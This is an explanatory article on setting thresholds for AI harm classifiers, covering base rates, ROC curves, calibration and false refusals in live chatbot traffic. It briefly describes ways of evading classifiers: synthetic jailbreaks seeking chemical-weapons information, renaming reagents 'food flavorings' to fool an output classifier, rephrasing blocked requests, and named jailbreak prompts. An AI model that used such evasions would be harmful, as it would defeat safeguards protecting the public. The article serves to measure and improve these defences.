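# Choosing thresholds for deployed harm classifiers: base rates and the unequal costs of error

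## What a harm classifier does and the two ways it errs

A harm classifier is a model that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful under a stated policy. Companies that offer large language models, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, run these classifiers alongside the main model to catch requests for things like a nerve agent recipe or working ransomware. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system intervenes when a score passes it. Otherwise, the user gets an ordinary answer. A low threshold stops more harmful requests, but it also blocks more legitimate requests from students, nurses and security engineers. Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more harmful ones through.

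### One request, from score to response

A security engineer at a hospital might ask a chatbot how attackers got into another hospital's network in a widely reported breach. The request is legitimate, but it uses most of the same words as a request from somebody planning a breach. Researchers call such an example a hard negative. Before the main model answers, the classifier gives the request a score, say 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text that the engineer never typed can also affect the score. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models also cover memory, files and web search results.

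The system answers the engineer's request at a threshold of 0.7 but flags it at 0.5, so the developer must decide in advance what a flag leads to. One option is to block the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes a refusal that names a policy area such as "cyber" and can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. It warns that benign security work can trigger one. Another option is to fall back to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for some offensive security requests to Opus 5, though it blocks outright any attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The system can also answer normally and log the exchange for a person to review.

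OpenAI leaves this choice to the developers who use its free moderation service. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI advises developers to treat such scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. That seems right, since a film archive would have no reason to block the frame. Whether content is harmful always depends on somebody's policy, so the right action for a given score can differ between products.

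A classifier is separate from the refusals that a language model learns in training. Those refusals are ordinary text with no score attached, so a developer who wants slightly fewer of them has no threshold to move and must retrain the model or change its instructions. The two defences work together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, in this case to obtain chemical weapons information. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to over 95%.

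Classifiers also differ in what text they score:

- An input classifier scores the request. It can act before the model has written anything.
- An output classifier scores the answer without the request, and can stop an answer that turns harmful after an innocent-looking prompt.
- An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe why this helps: attackers had instructed a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that had only the answer to go on.

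Many classifiers are themselves language models that developers have trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how a score comes from such a model. It assigns a raw value $z$ to each of the two words, and a standard formula converts the pair into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

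When an answer appears on the user's screen word by word, the classifier has to score it as it is being generated. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. A long harmless answer therefore has many chances to be cut off by mistake. In one of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of recent tokens so that a single unusually high score doesn't end an answer.

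### Four outcomes and five rates

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are an invented example for 1,000 requests that reviewers have labelled by hand.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (caught) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (answered as usual) | 900 |
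| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The two errors are the 20 misses and the 45 false positives. A false positive becomes a false refusal when the system responds to the flag by blocking; if the system only logs the exchange, the user never notices. Five rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of traffic that is harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It needs a unit, because the share of harmful messages and the share of users who ever send one can be very different numbers.
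- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. Here the classifier's false positive rate is 5%, because it flags 5% of all harmless requests, but its precision is 64%, because 36% of the requests it flags are harmless. Precision also depends on the base rate, and it drops steeply when harm is much rarer than one request in ten.

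The flag rate ties the others together. With base rate $b$:

$$\text{flag rate} = b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Published figures do not always keep the flag rate and the false positive rate apart. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of Claude traffic, and they define this as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the same work, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. These are different quantities, though the slip does little damage here. For any classifier better than chance the flag rate is at least as high as the false positive rate, so 0.05% works as a ceiling.

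Errors of both kinds often come from surface features of the text. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation by language models, includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur or profanity, and OLMo-2-7B, a model with few false alarms, did not flag it, though two other models did. The benchmark also includes a false alarm, in which a model flagged a person's harmless remark about themselves as unsafe.

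### Moving the threshold

Six invented requests are enough to show how one error turns into the other.

| Request | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware that encrypts a company's servers | 0.93 | Harmful |
| Build a copy of a bank's login page that collects passwords | 0.72 | Harmful |
| Explain how attackers got into a hospital in a known breach | 0.58 | Harmless |
| Write a "backup script" that sends a colleague's saved passwords to me | 0.44 | Harmful |
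| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 0.31 | Harmless |
| Balance the equation for photosynthesis | 0.02 | Harmless |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system blocks only the ransomware, with two misses and no false refusals. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 catches the fake login page without adding a false refusal. At 0.5, the system catches nothing more and refuses the hospital engineer. At 0.4, it also catches the password script, leaving no misses and one false refusal, and at 0.3 it refuses the question about cleaning products too. No threshold sorts all six correctly, because the password script scores below the engineer's question, so any threshold low enough to catch the script also refuses the engineer.

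Tests on larger sets of prompts show the same trade-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that stricter settings of a safety filter reduced the share of harmful prompts answered but increased refusals of legitimate ones. It also shows that the best threshold depends on the measure used. The best threshold for classifying prompts was 0.60 as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, but 0.74 on a related measure of what the whole system finally did with each prompt.

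Many classifier developers have simply used a threshold of 0.5, which looks neutral but has no special justification. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two widely used classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, reached their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Each point on the curve, called an operating point, gives the pair of error rates that the developer gets by choosing that threshold (the miss rate is one minus the true positive rate). For the six requests above, a threshold of 0.65 gives a false positive rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 2/3, while a threshold of 0.4 gives a false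 positive rate of 1/3 and a true positive rate of 1.

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores produce the diagonal between those two corners, while a perfect classifier's curve would pass through the top left corner. Each axis shows a rate within one class, harmful or harmless, so a change in the base rate alone does not alter the curve. For the same reason, calculating precision from the curve requires knowing the base rate.

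Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the six-request example, the harmful request scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the area is 0.89. But the area averages over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a product with millions of users is workable only at the very low rates at the far left of the curve.

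### A better classifier and a different threshold

Changing the threshold picks another point on the same curve, whereas improving the classifier changes the curve itself. Suppose the raw scores of harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions of the same width, with the harmful scores centred higher. A better classifier puts a wider gap between the two centres. The table gives the true positive rate for gaps of two and three standard deviations.

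| False positive rate | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% |

A developer who changes only the threshold moves up or down one column, reducing one kind of error and increasing the other. Moving from the left column to the right takes better training data, a larger classifier or more context, and it catches more harm at the same false positive rate. A classifier can have a large area under the curve and still miss most harm when false positives must be rare. The weaker classifier has an area of 0.92, but it catches only one harmful request in seven at a rate of one false positive per thousand harmless requests.

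A fair comparison of classifiers therefore holds one error rate fixed. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and measured the true positive rate at a fixed limit on false positives. The true positive rate rose with classifier size and, in a separate test, with the amount of training data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paid people to attack them. The older pair of input and output classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. Two failures is a small number for estimating a rate, but the lower rate is consistent with the argument for giving the classifier both sides of the conversation.

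The trade-off between the two errors improved between versions of the older system. Sharma and colleagues set the first prototype's thresholds for robustness, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Raising the thresholds would have cut that figure but let more attacks through. For the improved version, they expanded the rules on what counts as harmless and made the training data more varied. Its false positive rate was about 1.74% on production traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded against it. A threshold change alone cannot reduce both errors. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the attackers had written their prompts against the old one.

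### What a score of 0.2 means

An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squared every score in the six-request table, the curve would stay the same, though the threshold of 0.4 would have to become 0.16 to flag the same requests. So a classifier can rank requests very well even when its scores can't be read as probabilities.

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, a fifth of the items it scores 0.2 are harmful. A developer can then read a threshold of 0.2 as "refuse when the chance of harm exceeds one in five". Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its own verdict, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. If the average confidence in a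 bin is 95% but only 80% of the verdicts were right, the gap is 15 points.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on nine classifiers and found all of them poorly calibrated. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on responses, and several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%. Newer classifiers still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest at telling safe from unsafe, has less reliable confidence scores than a lesser-known rival designed to make them reliable.

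Some miscalibration is easy to fix. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reduced the calibration error of a classifier that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5% by rescaling its scores with a single constant. The same paper describes a problem that rescaling cannot fix. A classifier that wrote out its reasoning before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold did almost nothing. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

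*FlexGuard* (2026) instead trains a classifier to spread its risk scores from 0 to 100, so that one model can serve a strict product with a threshold of 20, a moderate one at 40 and a loose one at 60. These thresholds work only as long as a given score keeps indicating the same level of risk. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that they may then need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores.

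## Why high precision on a balanced test becomes many false refusals in use

A classifier's precision depends on what share of the examples are harmful. In a balanced test set, half are, but live chatbot traffic may contain only one harmful message for every several thousand harmless ones. With the same error rates in both settings, 99% of the classifier's flags can be correct on the test but only 1% in use.

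### Precision from Bayes' rule

At a base rate of $b$, the rightly flagged part of the flag rate is $b \times \text{TPR}$. Precision is that part divided by the whole flag rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}}$$

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given harm into the chance of harm given a flag.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. On a balanced test of 2,000 requests, it produces 950 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. A company then runs it on ten million requests, of which we assume one in 10,000 is harmful. (Estimating the real base rate takes work on live traffic.) The classifier again catches 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which adds 99,990 false flags. Precision falls to 950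 out of 100,940, or 0.94%. If the system blocks whatever it flags, it refuses about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops.

The same rule is easier to use in odds, meaning the ratio of harmful to harmless items:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

For this classifier the second factor is 95, which is all the classifier contributes. It raises the odds of harm from 1:1 to 95:1 on the balanced test, and from 1:9,999 to about 1:105 in live traffic. Harm is so rare in live traffic that the odds remain low even after a flag, but the flag is still informative, since a reviewer who reads flagged requests will find harm about 94 times as often as one who reads requests at random.

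A precision of 50% would require a TPR/FPR ratio of 9,999. At the same recall, that means a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false flag in roughly 10,500 harmless requests. A precision of 90% would require a false positive rate nine times lower than that. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 1,000 harmful requests instead of 950 would raise precision from 0.94% to 0.99%.

The table gives precision at other base rates and false positive rates, always with a true positive rate of 95%.

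| Base rate | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |

If a classifier catches nearly all harm, its precision is about one half when the false positive rate equals the base rate, as the diagonal shows. Precision falls quickly as the false positive rate rises above the base rate. Whether a precision of one half, or of one in a hundred, is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of error is.

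### The same problem in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) seems to have been the first paper to work through the problem in full for computer security. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

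Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70%, which he thought more realistic, and the same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be real.

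Axelsson grouped the log records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then produce about 100 false alarms a day. At most two alarms a day would be real intrusions, or about 2% of the total, and he expected the security officer to stop paying attention at that point. He compared his requirement with published tests and found that several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but he doubted that their results would hold outside the test.

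Axelsson concluded that one should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to catch, not the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. This applies directly to harm classifiers. His target that at least half the alarms be real is less suitable for them. He based it on the patience of a single officer, citing research that operators in power stations and other plants tend to distrust an alarm that is wrong half the time. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, no officer handles the alarms, and each false alarm blocks a user's harmless request.

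The same arithmetic applies to screening for other rare things. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, reports that at a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the citations flagged by GPT-5.1 would be bad. By the odds form, a flag from that model only doubles the odds that a citation is bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations but had a precision below 3%, because they also flagged so many good ones. *HALLMARK* also points out that the ratio TPR/FPR does not depend on the base rate, so the tool with the higher precision on a balanced test also has the higher precision in use, as long as the error rates carry over.

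### The harmful share in public test sets

Most widely used tests of harm classifiers contain a far larger share of harmful text than a general-purpose chatbot is likely to receive. WildGuardTest, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built for *WildGuard*, has 1,756 labelled prompts, of which 810 (46%) are harmful. Only 17% of its labelled responses are harmful, so F1 scores for prompts and responses are not comparable. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones (44%). *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* added 520 plainly harmful instructions from AdvBench to the XSTest prompts, so 74% of its test is harmful.

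ToxicChat is closer to real traffic. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it from 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and found 7.1% of them toxic. But they scored classifiers only on the prompts that people had labelled by hand, which raises the toxic share because it leaves out those that an automatic filter had already judged clearly harmless. The ToxicChat test that Rao and colleagues used has 362 harmful prompts out of 2,853, or 13%.

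These differences alone can change a classifier's reported scores, even if its behaviour stays the same. The next table applies the classifier from the worked example, with the same 95% and 1% rates, to each mix.

| Test set | Harmful share | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and XSTest together | 74% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 46% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
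| XSTest | 44% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| ToxicChat, hand-labelled test prompts | 13% | 98.5% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| ToxicChat, all prompts | 7.1% | 98.7% | 87.9% | 91.3% |
| Traffic with one harmful request in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.94% | 1.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is highest in the bottom row, where precision is very low. It is a poor guide there because almost all requests are harmless, so a system that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same traffic. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of harmful and harmless items classified correctly, is 97% in every row, so it doesn't reflect the loss of precision either. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, criticises both measures on these grounds. Even a low false positive rate can produce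 an unmanageable number of false alarms when almost everyone screened is healthy.

Average precision needs more care. It averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold moves, and a classifier that scores at random gets an average precision equal to the base rate. On the test in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, where the filter's average precision was 0.997, random scores would already get 0.74. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), a study of accident records, corrects for this floor with a rescaled score:

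$$S = \frac{AP - b}{1 - b}$$

Random scores now get 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The Jev filter gets about 0.99, so its ranking really was good.

This score is only partly neutral to the base rate, although the study calls it neutral. Rescaling fixes the two ends of the scale, but values between them can still change with the base rate. For example, a classifier might rank every harmful item below the top 1% of harmless items and above all the others. Its area under the ROC curve would be 0.99 at any base rate. Its average precision would be about 0.95 on a balanced test and about 0.005 with one harmful item in 10,000, and rescaling would change those figures only to 0.91 and 0.005.

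Some test sets contain no harmless examples. Rao and colleagues list two, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and the HarmBench prompts (239). Any classifier that flags at least one prompt in these sets has 100% precision, even if it flags everything, and these sets can't measure its false positive rate.

The true and false positive rates do not depend on the share of test examples that are harmful, unlike accuracy, precision and F1. So a developer can put the two rates from a test into the formula with a realistic base rate and get a usable estimate of precision in use.

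*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical behaviour by language models, reports precision this way. It assumes a base rate of 8%, drawn partly from ToxicChat, and acknowledges that the share of malicious user requests is only a proxy for the rate of bad model behaviour. At that base rate, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of 89%, but at one in 10,000 it would have a precision of only 0.94%. Precision reported this way is therefore only as reliable as the assumed base rate, and the rate of toxic language of every kind is a poor guide to how often people ask for help with, say, nerve agents.

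### Why the error rates change too

We have so far assumed that the error rates stay fixed when the base rate changes. That is true only if the test contains the same kinds of harmful and harmless examples as the traffic, in the same proportions within each class, which is rarely the case.

Test negatives (the harmless examples) can be much harder than ordinary traffic. The safe prompts in XSTest deliberately resemble unsafe ones, and Rao and colleagues also wrote harmless prompts that look dangerous, in the style of "How to kill a Python process?" On the XSTest prompts, the system in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* refused 27 of 250 safe requests (10.8%) at a threshold of 0.5, and its filter caused 24 of those refusals. The filter also blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, so its precision was 97% even though it flagged nearly a tenth of the harmless ones. Precision was this high largely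 because the test had few harmless prompts relative to harmful ones. The false positive rate would probably be lower in a general chatbot, where most questions look nothing like these.

Other tests have negatives that are too easy. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured the gap for detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to override its own. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and flagged 1.2% of the harmless examples there. They then tried it on harmless prompts about security and related topics:

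| Harmless prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 1.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 31% |
| Security-related prompts written to resemble attacks | 48% |

No threshold would have fixed the detector, because its scores on security-related prompts were mostly extreme. In one training run, it wrongly scored 32% of them at 0.9 or higher and scored 63% at 0.1 or lower. A crude filter made of keywords and fixed patterns had no false positives on ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the security-related prompts.

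Shire and Kim warn that these rates come from a stress test and do not estimate the rate in use. To get from one to the other, a developer needs to know what share of harmless traffic consists of hard negatives. If that share is $h$, then

$$\text{FPR in use} = h \times \text{FPR}_{\text{hard}} + (1-h) \times \text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

A detector that flags 31% of harmless security requests and 1.2% of other harmless requests would have a false positive rate of about 1.5% in a product where 1% of harmless requests are about security. In a product for security engineers, where half the harmless requests might be about security, the rate would be about 16%, which could make the detector useless there even if 1.5% is tolerable in the first product.

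Training on hard negatives is only a partial fix. When Shire and Kim added them to the training data, false positives nearly disappeared on the specially written prompts but largely remained on the prompts from public collections. A developer who writes the training and test examples in the same style could therefore see almost no false positives on the test and still have the problem in production.

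A detector's false positive rate can depend on the format of the text as well as its subject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt injection detectors on text that an AI agent receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs in one simulated environment and 67% in another. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Removing the field labels from a set of tool outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20% to 6.7%, though the information was the same.

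Recall depends just as much on which harmful examples are in the test. The Jev filter blocked 99% of the AdvBench prompts but 91% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, which are less blatant. Liu found a far larger gap for PIGuard. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on each test, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in a benchmark whose inputs resembled its training data but only 2% in one of the agent environments.

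Axelsson had noticed a version of this in 2000. In a large test of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the test could not have shown whether unfamiliar harmless activity would cause more false alarms. Shire and Kim's results suggest his suspicion was reasonable.

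### What a flag rate implies about precision

Developers rarely publish their precision, but some publish a flag rate, and that alone sets a limit, because a classifier cannot rightly flag more than all the harm there is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{\text{flag rate}} \le \frac{b}{\text{flag rate}}$$

If 0.01% of requests are harmful and a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, at least four of every five flags fall on harmless requests, so precision is at most 20%. With a recall of 95%, precision is 19%. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for Claude traffic but do not publish a base rate with it, so these precision figures are illustrations, not estimates for their system.

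The same limit means that for at least half of those flags to be right, at least 0.025% of requests, or one in 4,000, would have to be harmful. A claim of high precision at a known flag rate therefore implies a minimum rate of harmful requests.

When harmful requests outnumber flagged ones, comparing the two rates gives an upper limit on recall instead of precision. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful and the classifier flagged 0.05%, it would miss at least half the harm, even if every flag were correct. These limits describe only the best case, and a classifier can stay within them and still perform badly. For example, if 0.01% of traffic were harmful, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of requests at random would have a precision of 0.01%.

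### From messages to sessions and users

A rate per message can look negligible and still affect many people, because people send many messages. If each harmless message has a chance $p$ of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance that a user gets at least one in $n$ messages is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p$ = 0.05%, 0.5% of users will have had at least one false flag after 10 messages, about 5% after 100 and 39% after 1,000. Somebody who uses a chatbot for work may reach 1,000 messages within months. An agent that makes thousands of automatic calls a day is almost certain to be falsely flagged at some point, and one flag may be enough to stop a long task.

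In practice, though, errors are correlated and tend to fall on the same people. The hospital security engineer who asks about one breach will ask about others, and Shire and Kim's results show how reliably a detector can go wrong on a single subject. People also rephrase refused requests, which often produces a second false flag. When a classifier reads the whole conversation, a file or earlier message that raised the score once is still there at the next turn and can raise it again.

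Clustering changes who is affected, even when the total number of false flags stays the same. Suppose a million harmless users send 1,000 messages each and the average false positive rate is 0.05%. There will be about 500,000 false flags in either of these cases:

| | Users with at least one false flag | Users with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every user has a rate of 0.05% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% of users have a rate of 1%, the rest have none | 5% | 5% |

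So 39% is an upper estimate, and clustering lowers it. But in the second case the affected users get ten false flags each on average, and they may find the product nearly unusable. The last column matters to a developer who suspends accounts after repeated flags. Waiting for a second flag would spare most of the harmless users who had received one if errors were independent, but it spares almost none of them when errors are clustered, because the security engineer is nearly as certain to get a second false flag as a first.

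Liu measured an example of this, using tasks instead of users. He ran the detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. Three of the detectors flagged similar shares of the outputs but blocked different shares of the tasks.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
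| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |

A task had 3.5 outputs on average. If every task had that number and errors were independent, these detectors would have blocked between 70% and 74% of tasks. They blocked fewer, partly because some tasks had more outputs than others. That cannot explain the differences between detectors, since all three ran on the same tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs but blocked the fewest tasks, so its false flags must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. The error rate per output was not enough to predict how many tasks would fail, so a developer who cares about failed tasks has to count them directly.

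The base rate also depends on whether the unit is a request, a session (a single conversation) or a user. In the worked example, 1,000 of ten million requests were harmful, so the base rate per request is 0.01%. Suppose the ten million requests came from 100,000 users who sent 100 each. If 1,000 users sent one harmful request each, the base rate per user is 1%, but if 20 users sent 50 each, it is 0.02%. The rate per session falls somewhere between the rates per request and per user. When a flag leads to a decision about a person, such as closing an account, the relevant rate is the one per user.

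Axelsson had the same difficulty with log records. He treated ten records as one event and acknowledged that this avoided the question of how much data a detector should see before it counts as having missed an intrusion. Similarly, a chatbot classifier that lets through the first three messages of a harmful conversation and stops the fourth has missed three messages, but may still count as having caught the session.

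Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If a classifier has 95% recall and its errors are independent, someone who sends 20 versions of a harmful request has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Missed requests cluster too, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again.

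## Measuring base rates and errors on live traffic

A base rate of one harmful request in 10,000 is hard to check because a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Reviewers also disagree about what is harmful. For example, the annotators of *SEA-SafeguardBench* disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family is safe. The benchmark gives items without a clear majority a third label, "sensitive", then counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Both choices are defensible, but each changes the measured base rate.

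Outsiders can rarely check a developer's figures because the logs are private. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of OpenAI's moderation service on production traffic. They could not share that test set for privacy and legal reasons, so they published results on other data. Attackers also change their wording once a classifier starts to block them, so one month's estimate may not fit the next.

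### Published estimates

The largest public logs come from services whose users agreed to publication. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT without an account from April 2023 to May 2024 and collected about a million conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of user messages, and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier must have missed many toxic messages.

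These are flag rates, which can be far from the base rate. On ToxicChat's hand-labelled test prompts, Lin and colleagues found that the 2023 version of OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%. It therefore raised about one flag for every seven toxic prompts.

The share of messages flagged depends on the population as well as the classifier. The same service flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share. *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection covering several chatbots, reports 2.9%. People who use a free anonymous service probably ask for different things than people who post their conversations, and both groups may differ from a company's paying customers.

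"Toxic" is also much broader than what most harm classifiers look for. Sexual content made up 88.51% of the user messages that the moderation service flagged in WildChat, which leaves at most 0.7% of all user messages for everything else. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's traffic and hateful threats in 0.017%. A random sample elsewhere in the same paper has about twice those shares, 0.09% and 0.03%. That sample had only about 6,000 prompts, so the higher figures come from roughly five prompts and two prompts, and chance could explain the difference.

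Whether you count messages or users can change which kind of misuse looks more common. Zhao and colleagues counted how often people pasted in well-known jailbreak prompts from the internet. "Narotica" appeared more often than "Do Anything Now" (3,903 times versus 2,337), but it came from fewer users (211 versus 531), who each sent it about 18 times on average.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports base rates both by user and by message. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because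 the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

Measuring the rate per message can also miss harm that no single message shows. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. In those cases, a session or a user is the better unit.

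A product built for people in distress has a much higher base rate. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company that makes the mental health chatbot Ash, audited 20,000 sessions with it. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 sessions without seeing any classifier's output and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1.0%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

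| Source | What was counted | Unit and population | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Toxic content | Messages, free anonymous service, 2023–24 | Flags from either of two classifiers | 10.46% |
| Lin and colleagues | Toxic content | First messages, Vicuna demo, spring 2023 | Human labels after an automatic filter | 7.1% |
| *ShareChat* | Toxic content | Messages, several chatbots | Flags from OpenAI's moderation service | 2.9% |
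| Stamatis and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury | Sessions, users who shared data for research, 2025 | Clinicians' labels on a random sample | 1.0% |
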